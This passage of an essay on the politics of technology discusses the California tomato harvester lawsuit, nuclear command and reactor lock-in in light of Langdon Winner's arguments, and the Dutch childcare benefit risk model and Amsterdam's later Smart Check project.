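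University officials had not studied who would gain or lose from their research. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* reports that in 1978 James Kendrick, the vice-president for agricultural sciences, admitted to a California Assembly committee that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the impact of its research. He said their main concern was producing food and fibre. A spokesman for the United Farm Workers asked for a halt to research that displaced workers until someone had studied its social effects and the state had arranged compensation. The union did not oppose machines as such. According to The Nation's *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, it told the university's regents that researchers had done "a very good half of the job".

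In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers, and a number of farm workers sued the university. They accused it of improperly favouring large farms, food processors and machinery manufacturers, and claimed that some regents had interests in companies that profited from its research. Over the next eight years the plaintiffs dropped most of their claims or had them dismissed. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Setback for Research* said that the suspicions of conflict of interest and favouritism had never been proved.

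The surviving claim concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for agricultural research. In November 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ruled that the university had to give primary consideration to small family farmers when it spent this money. He gave it 90 days to produce a plan and said it should be ready to report to the court every year for five years. The university's lawyers objected that this threatened academic freedom.

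On 25 May 1989 the California Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*. The judges wrote that "the judiciary is not the forum to debate national farm policy." They noted that the phrase "small family farmer" appears in neither the Hatch Act nor its legislative history, and that the federal Department of Agriculture had approved the university's procedures. Congress had declared in 1977 that no agricultural programme should put family farms at an unfair economic disadvantage, but it had asked only for an annual report to enforce this.

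The university won without having to show that its research was harmless. The trial court never decided whether research paid for under the Hatch Act had injured small farmers or anyone else, so the appeal did not settle that question.

A victory in court would have come too late for most of the people the harvester had displaced. When the plaintiffs filed the suit, machines had been picking nearly all of California's processing tomatoes for about a decade. Judge Marsh's order concerned future research and would not have brought back growers who had already left. It also covered only federally funded projects. Federal money made up about 3 per cent of the research budget, although the Los Angeles Times reported that it helped to support 528 of 1,327 projects.

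This fits Winner's view that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. But the judges left farm policy to Congress and the Department of Agriculture, which could still have changed the rules for research or paid for work on small farms. FERN, an American news organisation that covers food and farming, reports that the failed suit led to some new funding.

### McCormick's machines

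Winner uses the moulding machines at the McCormick reaper works as an example of the opposite situation, in which an employer bought machinery to break a union. Robert Ozanne, in the 1967 history that Winner relies on, quotes Cyrus McCormick II as wanting to "weed out the bad element among the men", by which he meant the skilled workers who had organised the union.

McCormick could not have known in advance that the machines would make poor, costly castings, so the results do not support Winner's inference that McCormick had no economic reason to buy them. He may have hoped for cheaper castings as well as a weaker union, and a failed attempt to cut costs would have looked much the same in the accounts. The quotation is better evidence of his purpose than the machines' poor performance. The timing also supports Ozanne, because the moulders had won a strike in the spring of 1885, shortly before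 McCormick installed the machines.

The machines' role in the union's defeat is less certain. Winner himself mentions police repression and the Haymarket bombing of May 1886, after which the Chicago authorities arrested labour leaders and raided their meeting places. His only cited source on the moulding machines is Ozanne, whose account would be more secure if another historian had checked it against the company's papers.

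Employers have also used the tomato harvester against organised workers. After tomato pickers in Ohio went on strike in 1978, the Campbell Soup Company told its growers there to harvest by machine the following year. California growers had adopted the harvester a decade earlier mainly because they had lost their braceros. The same machine may be used to control workers in one place and spread for other reasons elsewhere, so we can't sort machines by whether they were designed for control.

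### Feenberg on neutral-looking standards

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg tries to explain how a design can favour powerful people even when its designers are competent and mean no harm. He calls his approach critical constructivism. He accepts much of SCOT but thinks constructivists have trouble explaining why some groups have so much more power than others.

Feenberg's explanation starts from operational autonomy, the freedom of managers to make technical decisions without answering to the workers or communities those decisions affect. This freedom lets them leave many harms out of their calculations. Engineers then look for the most efficient solution, and their reasoning may be sound, but only the costs that managers have to pay count as inefficiency. Over time these priorities become part of ordinary professional practice. Feenberg calls the way a design combines social and technical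 requirements a *technical code*, and engineers can follow one without knowing whose interests shaped it.

Cost per ton, for example, includes the picker's wages and the price of the harvester, because the grower pays both. It leaves out what happens to the picker after she loses her job, because the grower doesn't pay for that. An engineer who tries to reduce the cost per ton will count the removal of farm workers' jobs purely as a saving, even if he has no opinion about the workers.

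The lawsuit is another example. The university reviewed research proposals for scientific merit, and acknowledged that it had no procedure for assessing their consequences for particular groups. William Hoerger, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said that small farmers needed help with management, finance and marketing more than expensive new techniques. Reviewers could judge every proposal fairly on scientific merit without considering whether he was right.

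Feenberg combines the constructivists' interest in where designs come from with Winner's interest in their effects. But his theory could become too easy to confirm. If we call a design biased whenever it is efficient and profitable, almost every successful machine will count as biased. To show that a standard is biased, we need to find a workable alternative design that people judging by another standard would have chosen.

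The historian David Noble, whose research Winner describes, found an alternative design in automated machine tools. In a record-playback system, a skilled machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records the movements. With numerical control, a programmer can write the instructions in an office. The components are similar, but the first system leaves machinists with more knowledge and therefore more bargaining power. Winner names no comparable alternative to the tomato harvester, such as a cheap machine for small farms. Feenberg's argument therefore applies better to the university's choice of research projects than to the details of the harvester's design.

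He also uses it to explain why Soviet factories resembled capitalist ones. In his view, the Soviets adopted a system of control from above along with Western machinery and management methods. If he is right, a design can preserve an imbalance of power after its original owners are gone, which is a stronger claim about artifacts than SCOT allows. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting obedient workers, so the resemblance does not show that the machinery was responsible.

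Feenberg wants the people whom designers ignored to press their demands in public, and experts to turn those demands into technical requirements. He says many early environmental reforms are now standard engineering practice and that people have forgotten the protests behind them. The United Farm Workers asked for something similar in 1978. If the university had studied the effects of its machines and the state had compensated displaced workers, researchers could have kept improving the harvester, but the harm to the pickers would have counted in deciding whether to develop it.

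## Nuclear weapons and reactors: technologies said to require a form of authority

The University of California could have put its money into a cheaper harvester, and the state could have compensated the pickers. Winner thinks that in most of his examples, as in this one, people could have built or arranged a similar device with very different political results. He also discusses a stronger claim, that adopting some technologies means adopting a particular kind of political life, and that redesigning them would make little difference. He calls these inherently political technologies, and his clearest example is the atomic bomb.

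### Four versions of the claim

Winner draws two distinctions. The first is between technologies that *require* a political arrangement and those that are only strongly compatible with one. By "require" he means practical necessity, as a car requires wheels. The second is between arrangements internal to the technology's operation, such as who gives orders in a power station, and those in the society outside.

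In an 1872 essay against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority, Friedrich Engels argued that work inside a factory would require authority no matter who owned the factory. He asked readers to imagine that the revolution had succeeded and workers owned the cotton mill. The cotton would still have to pass through several operations in order, and the steam engine would still set the pace, so everyone would have to keep the same hours. Engels concluded that a big factory's machinery was more despotic than small capitalists had ever been. Marx had been more hopeful in *Capital*, where he wrote that modern industry sweeps away the old division of labour by technical means.

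Engels imagined a factory without owners and asked what discipline would remain, which was a good test. But he took the steam engine for granted. In the early twentieth century, many factories gave machines their own electric motors, so one machine could stop while the rest ran. Managers generally kept fixed hours anyway, which suggests that the engine was never the only reason for them.

The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that railways required the first administrative hierarchies in American business. After two of its passenger trains collided head-on in October 1841, the Western Railroad in Massachusetts set out who was responsible for what along each stretch of line. Chandler thought a small family firm could not have managed such a system. Winner finds his evidence impressive but says it leaves open whether large systems require hierarchy or are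 merely well suited to it. Defenders of workers' control pointed to car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. Somebody has to decide which train waits on a single track, but the staff could elect that person.

Winner uses plutonium to illustrate how a technology can affect society at large. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors and can be used as fuel or as the explosive in a bomb. He relies on Russell Ayres, who argued in a 1975 law review article that widespread use of plutonium fuel would put pressure on civil liberties. The authorities would want background checks, wiretaps and informers to prevent theft, and if someone did steal plutonium, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming.

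Advocates of solar power made the milder claim that small, scattered solar equipment suited local democracy because communities could understand and control it. They did not say that it required democracy.

| | Inside the technology's own operation | In society at large |
|---|---|---|
| **Requires** | Engels on the cotton mill, Chandler on railways, Winner on the bomb | Ayres on plutonium fuel, once theft is a real danger |
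| **Strongly favours** | Many large systems, on Winner's reading of Chandler's evidence | Solar power, according to its advocates |

The claims about society at large have held up less well than Ayres or the solar advocates expected. Winner doubted the solar advocates, saying the results would depend on the equipment and on the institutions people built around it. India's Bhadla solar park, in Rajasthan, has a capacity of more than 2,200 megawatts, greater than any single nuclear reactor's, and nearby villages have no more control over it than they would over a coal plant.

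Ayres was right about the pressure. In 1976 the British Parliament passed a law that let the Atomic Energy Authority's constables carry guns and pursue people suspected of stealing nuclear material. But France has burned recycled plutonium in its power stations since 1987, moving it under armed escort, and has kept its elections and courts. No one is known to have stolen enough plutonium for a bomb from a civilian plant, so the worst case remains untested. On present evidence, plutonium fuel belongs in the bottom row of the table. A government can also decline to use it, as the United States did when Presidents Ford and Carter halted commercial reprocessing in the late 1970s.

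Winner's deeper worry is that engineers' judgement of what works will settle questions that are partly moral. Once a system is running, anyone who objects to its effect on liberty or equality is likely to be told that their objection is impractical.

### Who may fire the bomb?

Winner says that a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command must control the bomb, and that "there is no other way." He thinks this holds under any kind of government, and that democracies have to keep the habits of nuclear command from spreading into the rest of public life.

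The United States did not have such a system at first, at least not one with the president in charge. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the order to bomb Japan to a directive of July 1945, which the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved. It told the air force to drop its first bomb on one of four cities once the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Nobody had to consult President Truman again before the attack on Nagasaki.

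Truman stopped further atomic bombing on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman could not bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people. The National Security Council put the president's authority in writing in 1948. Winner could fairly say that Truman took control because of what the bomb did to cities. But the United States had already destroyed two cities under a looser arrangement, and Kennedy saw no logical reason why the decision belonged to the president, telling the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that "history had given him this power."

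By then Eisenhower had secretly delegated some of this authority to his generals. Burr (2001) published the instructions, which gave top commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president in time. Emergencies included a missile attack on the United States and a major assault on American forces abroad. The assault did not have to be nuclear, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a conventional attack.

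To limit the risk, Eisenhower tightened the wording of the instructions, wanted only six or seven commanders to read them, and made the commanders' authority last only until they could reach the president or his stand-in. Notes of a 1958 meeting, which the National Security Archive helped to declassify, record his concern that commanders might pass the authority further down. Admiral Harry Felt apparently did. Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied command arrangements in the Pacific, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Felt had delegated it to officers below him because his headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the documents suggest that Kennedy and Johnson kept Eisenhower's instructions in force.

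Command was still "hierarchical" under delegation, as a defender of Winner might answer, because Eisenhower chose the officers, set the conditions and expected obedience, and sailors had no say. But the term "centralized" does not fit, because the instructions were meant to let officers use the weapons when the centre had been destroyed or cut off.

A government wants its weapons always to fire when it gives the order and never to fire otherwise, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compare how nine nuclear-armed states have dealt with it and find that each has struck a slightly different balance, which has also shifted over time. Governments that worry most about losing their leaders in a surprise attack tend to delegate, while those that worry most about accidents or disobedient officers keep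 tighter control.

Coded locks, which keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right numbers, are one way to keep control of it. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, recalled finding aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs at a NATO base there, guarded by one young American soldier. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to have such locks, but not Britain. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's. The navy had objected to locks in the 1960s because they implied that its officers might disobey orders. Each new prime minister also writes to the commanders of Britain's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

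India was long thought to keep most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which gives the centre control without any code. A submarine on patrol can't keep them apart, because the crew must have the complete weapon on board. The hardware therefore does affect who can fire, but the effect depends on how the bomb is deployed rather than on the bomb itself.

The rules on who may legally order the use of nuclear weapons give Winner better evidence. In the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian Alex Wellerstein observes that practically every nuclear-armed state seems to concentrate this authority. Regimes as different as France and North Korea have ended up with similar arrangements, as Winner would predict. There are exceptions on paper, such as Pakistan, which gives the decision to a committee.

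In the American case, though, part of the reason is the need for speed, which depends on strategy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) explains that the United States keeps its land-based missiles on high alert, with the option of launching them on warning of an attack. The president might then have about ten minutes to decide, which leaves little time to consult anyone. If the government gave up that option, it could require a second person's agreement and still keep its nuclear weapons.

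A rigid chain of command also does not remove unpredictable influences, although Winner says it must. Lewis and Tertrais open with Richard Nixon telling a group of congressmen in November 1973, at the height of the Watergate scandal, that he could pick up the telephone in his office and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. A system that reliably carries out the president's orders will do so even when the president is drunk or despairing.

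A narrower version of Winner's claim still holds. A government that wants usable nuclear weapons but no unauthorized use has to restrict who may fire them and make everyone else obey. It can still choose whether one person or several decide, and whether to rely on officers or locks to enforce the restriction. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry goes much further than Winner, arguing that these weapons are incompatible with democracy because they take the decision to go to war away from citizens and legislatures. Her description fits sole presidential authority well, but that authority rests largely on custom, as Knight-Boyle points out, so it is weak evidence about what the weapons themselves require.

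### Accuracy, know-how and French reactors

Constructivists have studied nuclear technology closely, and they dispute the idea that it could only have developed as it did. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie, who co-edited the collection that opens with Winner's essay, argues that missiles became more accurate because particular organisations wanted accuracy and persuaded others to pay for it. On his account, the improvement was not simply a result of engineers becoming more skilled.

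Accuracy matters mainly to someone who wants to destroy missiles in hardened silos. Analysts used a simple measure of a warhead's power to do this:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the explosive yield, and CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius within which half the warheads land. If engineers halve that radius, K quadruples. To get the same improvement from a bigger explosion, they would need eight times the yield.

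Similar guidance technology improved in different directions because its buyers wanted different things. The American navy built its first Polaris missiles mainly to threaten cities in retaliation, and moderate accuracy was enough for that. The air force wanted to hit Soviet missiles and bases, so it supported guidance laboratories that promised ever smaller errors. MacKenzie compares this with civil aviation, where airlines used the same kind of instruments but cared more about price and reliability than about further accuracy once their planes could navigate well enough.

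This matters for Winner's argument about command, because accurate missiles threaten the other side's missiles in their silos and so give each side a reason to launch before its own are hit. The ten-minute decision therefore depends partly on the accuracy that the air force and its laboratories chose to pursue. But MacKenzie's history also shows that an artifact can have political force, since accurate missiles on one side shortened the time that leaders on the other had to think.

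He does not deny such effects. In *Reactors, Weapons, X-Rays, and Solar Panels*, Sovacool quotes him as saying that technologies "are not neutral servants" of whatever political order adopts them, and that the accompanying changes to that order must also be engineered. Sovacool presents Winner's account of nuclear reactors as the classic example of social construction, which suggests how easily readers can confuse the two positions.

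In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and pass on by working together. They use this to challenge the usual view that nuclear weapons cannot be *uninvented* because the physics is in textbooks. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it did not test a copy until August 1949. If governments stopped designing weapons and the last experienced designers died, their successors would have to relearn much of the craft.

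The American government later experienced this on a small scale when it began refurbishing one of its warheads in the 2000s and found that it could no longer make a classified material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had retired or left. The work fell about a year behind. Engineers eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity that their modern methods removed.

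Fogbank supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since a written recipe was not enough to remake it. But it doesn't support the idea that a weapon is only what a community makes of it, because the new Fogbank failed for a chemical reason that nobody on either production team had understood. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument also does little to weaken Winner's. A state may need designers who pass on their skills in order to build new warheads, but officers can fire the existing ones without them.

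Gabrielle Hecht studied French reactors in *The Radiance of France* (1998). In the 1950s two state bodies built reactors of the same basic type, which used natural uranium for fuel, graphite to sustain the reaction and gas to carry away the heat. The atomic energy commission designed its reactors at Marcoule mainly to produce plutonium. Operators could refuel two of them while they were running, which helps to make plutonium for bombs because the fuel must come out early. The commission was thus preparing the means for a French bomb before the government officially decided to build one. At Chinon the nationalised electricity company, Électricité de France, gave priority to generating power. It also divided its contracts among many suppliers so that no private firm would control the project, whereas the commission preferred to build up a few strong companies.

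Hecht calls this *technopolitics*, the practice of designing or using technology to carry out political goals. Her evidence counts against Winner's statement that no alternative design of an inherently political technology would make a significant difference. The French designs affected whether the country could have a bomb and who would profit from nuclear power. But both designs made plutonium and needed guards. Winner's claim was about the guards, and Hecht's comparison doesn't show that a different reactor design could do without them.

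### How a reactor became hard to replace

In 1969 the French government gave up its national design and turned to American light-water reactors. These use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. They need enriched uranium, which the United States could supply cheaply because it had built huge enrichment plants for its weapons. Within two decades France got most of its electricity from these reactors.

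Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light water reactors more to their history than to their merits. Hyman Rickover, who ran the American navy's reactor programme, wanted a compact power source for submarines and chose light water. The navy paid to develop it and learned how to run it. When electricity companies became interested in nuclear power, the manufacturers already had experience with this design. General Electric and Westinghouse then sold a series of power stations in the 1960s at fixed prices that turned out to be far below cost. Rivals were still catching up when the big orders came.

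In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so the outcome did not look inevitable.

It is harder to say whether light water was the wrong choice. Cowan notes that experts considered it inferior, and the blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and says it blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. But engineers never got as much practice with the rival designs, so nobody knows how good those would have become. Some were plainly difficult. Britain began building an advanced gas-cooled station at Dungeness in 1965, and it produced no electricity until 1983. Cowan's argument requires only that light water won before anyone had established that it was the best design.

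The historian Thomas Hughes argued that as such systems grow, they acquire *momentum* from trained staff, specialised equipment, large investments and organisations that depend on them. His early example was the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia at very high pressure, and then looked for more uses for its expert engineers and expensive plant. By the late 1920s it had become part of the chemical combine I.G. Farben and was making petrol from coal, at a price that could not compete with imported oil. In December 1933 the combine signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed it a price and a market. Hughes thought momentum helped push the managers into signing. Momentum does not excuse them, since they could have closed the plant and taken the loss.

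Hughes meant momentum as an alternative to both social constructivism and technological determinism. In his view, society has more influence over young systems, and older systems have more influence over society. He did not think momentum was irresistible, and France's change of reactors supports that view. The government abandoned a design on which two powerful state bodies had spent more than a decade, and commission employees went on strike over the future of their jobs.

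David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive and slow. This further difficulty is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Winner also wrote that year that choice is widest at the start, but he gave less attention to how little people know then. A legislator who wanted to protect Californian tomato pickers in 1950 would have had to foresee both the harvester's success and the end of the Bracero programme.

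Collingridge advised expecting mistakes and making them easy to correct. This favours technologies that come in small units and take little time to build, so that a bad choice does not commit everyone for decades. Nuclear power stations are close to the opposite, because they are large and take years to build.

### Arthur's buyers

The economist Brian Arthur showed how a market can settle on one technology even when every buyer acts sensibly. He set out his model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and a later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), made it well known.

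Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value for later buyers, perhaps because engineers learn from experience or spare parts become easier to find.

At first people buy what they prefer. Once A has sold three more units than B, a buyer who prefers B compares 8 + 3 = 11 for A with 10 for B (leaving out the sales the two have in common), and buys A. Everyone else buys A too, so A's lead can only grow. The market has locked in once either one leads by more than 2.

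In this example, that takes nine buyers on average, and each technology has an equal chance of winning. If A starts with a lead of 2 because a navy has already bought two, its chance rises from one half to five sixths, whether or not the navy cared about later buyers.

Now let engineers improve B, so that it is worth 5 more to everybody. Whether this helps depends on how far ahead A already is:

| A's lead | Before B improves | After B improves by 5 |
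|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each buyer takes the one they prefer | Everyone buys B |
| 5 | Everyone buys A | Each buyer takes the one they prefer |
| 8 | Everyone buys A | Everyone buys A |

When A leads by 8 users, a buyer who prefers B still chooses A, because A is worth 8 + 8 = 16 to them and the improved B is worth 10 + 5 = 15. Once A leads by more than 7, the improvement changes no one's choice. If B had the eight extra users instead, it would be worth 23 to that buyer. It would be worth 21 to a buyer who prefers A, who now gets only 18. Both buyers would be better off with B in the lead, but neither gains by switching first.

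A small subsidy for B fails for the same reason. A large enough one works, but Arthur warns that it may then drive A out, so a government would struggle to keep both.

Some markets behave differently. If a technology becomes more expensive as more people use it, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, rival technologies can share the market. They may also share it when the benefits of experience level off, which may be why Canada's heavy-water reactors have survived alongside light-water reactors. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns A or B and that buyers do not look ahead. But General Electric and Westinghouse owned their designs and sold reactors below cost in the hope of later orders, which is the kind of strategy he leaves out.

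The model has no villain or ruling class, so it helps show what lock-in does not explain. It takes the numbers 10 and 8 as given, although constructivists would want to know why the navy and the electricity companies valued what they did. It also counts only buyers, which leaves out a family living next to the power station, however much the choice of reactor matters to them.

### Two stages of one process?

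Much of the quarrel between constructivists and their critics goes away if they are describing different stages of the same process. Pinch and Bijker study the period before closure, when several designs are still possible. Winner studies what happens later, after people have invested in a design and formed habits around it. Hughes's concept of momentum connects the two stages, and Arthur's buyers move from the first to the second within a few purchases. In the same industry, French engineers in 1955 had much more choice than French electricity customers did in 1985.

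But the reconciliation works better for lock-in than for the bomb. Truman took control of nuclear weapons in August 1945 because one aircraft could destroy a city, which was as true of the first bomb as of any later one. Momentum was not the reason, since the weapons had first been tested only three weeks earlier. If some technologies do require a form of authority, the requirement begins with the first working example, and people who wait for the technology to mature will miss its start.

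Design disputes continue at the later stage too. Kennedy added locks to weapons that had been in service for years, and the air force was still arguing for greater accuracy in the 1980s. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them around 1990. None of these changes was easy, but a historian who assumed the period of choice had ended would not look for them.

The reconciliation also does not change SCOT's rule about working machines. Hughes's and Arthur's arguments both require that trained staff, factories and accumulated experience actually make a technology better or cheaper. A strict constructivist can say only that people came to regard it as better. The two sides would make different predictions if everyone became convinced that a badly designed reactor was safe.

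Some people had no say at either stage. In *Being Nuclear* (2012), Hecht turned from French engineers to African uranium miners, including those who worked for a French-run company in Gabon from 1961 to 1999. Officials and companies disagreed over whether a uranium mine counted as a nuclear workplace, which affected whether miners were protected from radiation. The miners breathed radon while this dispute went on. The company needed their uranium both while engineers were arguing over graphite and light-water reactors and after light water had won.

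## Two Dutch systems for detecting benefit fraud: one harmed families for years, one was dropped

Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefit in the 2010s had little say over how the state checked their claims. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for officials to examine. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amsterdam's city government, which knew this history, spent several years developing a model for welfare applications. It tested the model for bias and consulted welfare recipients, then dropped the model after a trial of a few months.

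### How the tax authority picked families

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the scheme. The tax authority's benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, pays provisional amounts every month and calculates the final amount afterwards, so it wants to catch mistakes early.

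The finance ministry explained the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff gave the software thousands of old applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, and it gave weight to whatever separated the two groups. For example, a long distance between home and nursery might raise the score. Other indicators included income, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. Every month each application received a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than nine in ten scored below 0.2. Officials examined as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, so some people would be selected even in a month when every applicant was honest.

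The officials didn't see the score or the reason for it. This may have stopped them from prejudging a family, but they also couldn't tell a parent why the model had selected her. While they checked, a new applicant might wait several months for any money, and an existing claimant kept getting the old amount without the increase she had asked for. A parent could lose benefits she was entitled to if she didn't send the right documents or the office didn't record them properly.

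One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and everyone else got a higher score. Staff had included the indicator partly because of a 2013 scandal in which gangs brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address and claim benefits, and partly because they had found more mistakes in applications from foreigners. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator that year and concluded that the rules did not discriminate by design but might do so in practice. In October 2018 the office dropped the indicator from the childcare model because it had largely stopped predicting errors.

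The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it imposed fines totalling €2.75 million, partly because the office had kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), called this use of nationality racial profiling.

In a second letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the ministry argued that lacking Dutch nationality was never enough by itself to get an application selected. This is a weak defence because applications were ranked by score, so anything that raised a family's score could move it above another. The ministry argued more convincingly that most selected people scored high on several indicators and would probably have stayed in the top group if one answer had been different. But those people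 were disproportionately single, poor and without Dutch nationality. The ministry also found that a second indicator, meant to show how long someone had lived in the country, was linked to nationality.

### A small error and a large debt

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit is €10,000, and a mother pays only €1,800 of her €2,000 share, so the nursery receives €11,800. If the office covers the same proportion of that amount as it would of the full bill, she has to repay about €167. For years the office held that a parent in her position had no right to any benefit and had to repay the full €10,000.

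Officials did not always reclaim the full amount. Among the childcare applications that the model selected, they demanded back an average of 45 per cent. But the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the strict reading of the statute until October 2019, when it decided that the same statute allowed the office to pay a proportionate amount.

Politicians also wanted action on fraud. After the Bulgarian affair, Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a ministerial committee on it, and the benefits office began to treat whole groups as suspects. In 2014 it stopped paying more than 200 families because it suspected their childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud. The national ombudsman criticised this in 2017. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice").

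A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, examined the model more closely. It found that the office had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud and had made no statistical correction for bias. Amnesty International (2025) quotes its conclusion that risk-based checks had brought certain groups to officials' attention more often as possible fraudsters.

Dienst Toeslagen later compared 2,400 files and published its findings in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The law required officials to send a reminder before stopping a benefit. In the sample of childcare applications the model had selected, 221 parents had not fully answered a request for information, and officials sent a reminder to only 71 of them. For a while, some teams stopped the benefit at the same time as they sent the reminder.

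Amnesty International, in *Automating Suspicion* (2026), argues that a lack of transparency leaves people powerless to challenge risk profiling. That was true of the childcare model, because a mother who did not know that nationality had raised her score could hardly complain of discrimination. Even if she had seen the score, she would still have owed the €10,000. To win, she had to contest the official's decision. In the same sample of 600 childcare applications, 67 parents objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them won at least partly. Many of the other decisions may have been wrong too.

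### What the model added

Amnesty International presented the false accusations as a result of the model in its press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). It was more careful in its Q&A, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which called the model a small but important part of the scandal.

The figures fit the second description better. The model selected more than 80,000 people for checks on childcare or rent benefit, and by 2024 the state had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000. On those numbers, the model selected about one victim in six, and some of those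 it selected may have got into trouble through a different check.

The strict rule would probably have done much the same damage without the model. The office also selected families simply because they received a lot of childcare benefit, and Dienst Toeslagen used them as its comparison group. It found no sign that officials had treated the families selected by the model more harshly. Excluding files chosen because the parent was a recognised victim, 146 of the 500 childcare files selected by the model belonged to recognised victims, as did 145 of the 500 in the comparison group.

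This comparison has two weaknesses. The office chose equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits for both groups, so the sample cannot show whether the model led to more cuts. The other list relied partly on data that staff had prepared for the model. The Eindhoven case is better evidence. Officials there stopped the benefits of a whole group because they suspected the group's childminding agency.

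It is harder to say what the model would have done under a milder law. The nearest comparison is rent benefit, for which the office ran a similar model. For both benefits, the office reduced or stopped 60 to 70 per cent of the selected applications, but it accused the applicant of intent or gross negligence in 3,085 of 26,054 childcare cases, about 12 per cent, and in 612 of 66,828 rent cases, less than 1 per cent. People accused of this could lose the right to a personal repayment plan. Dienst Toeslagen suggests that the difference arose because, at times, any debt above a certain amount automatically led to the accusation. If so, selection by a model did much less harm where the debts were smaller.

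A milder law would not have prevented the delays or made it lawful to give foreigners a higher score. Nobody can directly test how the model would have worked under a milder law, because the office stopped using the model within weeks of the Council of State's change of mind. The office needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints.

The law also affected the model. Officials had applied the strict rule when deciding which example applications were incorrect, so the model gave high scores to people likely to fail a strict test. A low parental contribution often raised the score considerably. Later the office expanded the examples with results from checks on families the model had selected. A milder rule would have produced different examples and therefore different scores.

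Unlike a list of high claims, the software gave officials a score they could copy into other inquiries, and they did so in fraud investigations and in one inquiry into the financing of terrorism. The accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that this had not directly led to benefit cuts. But one office could now suspect a family because of a score from another office.

The law and how officials applied it therefore explain most of what families lost. The model mainly affected which families had to prove their claims, and it directed officials towards people with little money and no Dutch passport. This gave the model political force in Winner's sense, though less than the phrase "racist algorithm" suggests.

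### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers decided which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. It wanted Smart Check to make that first decision instead, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

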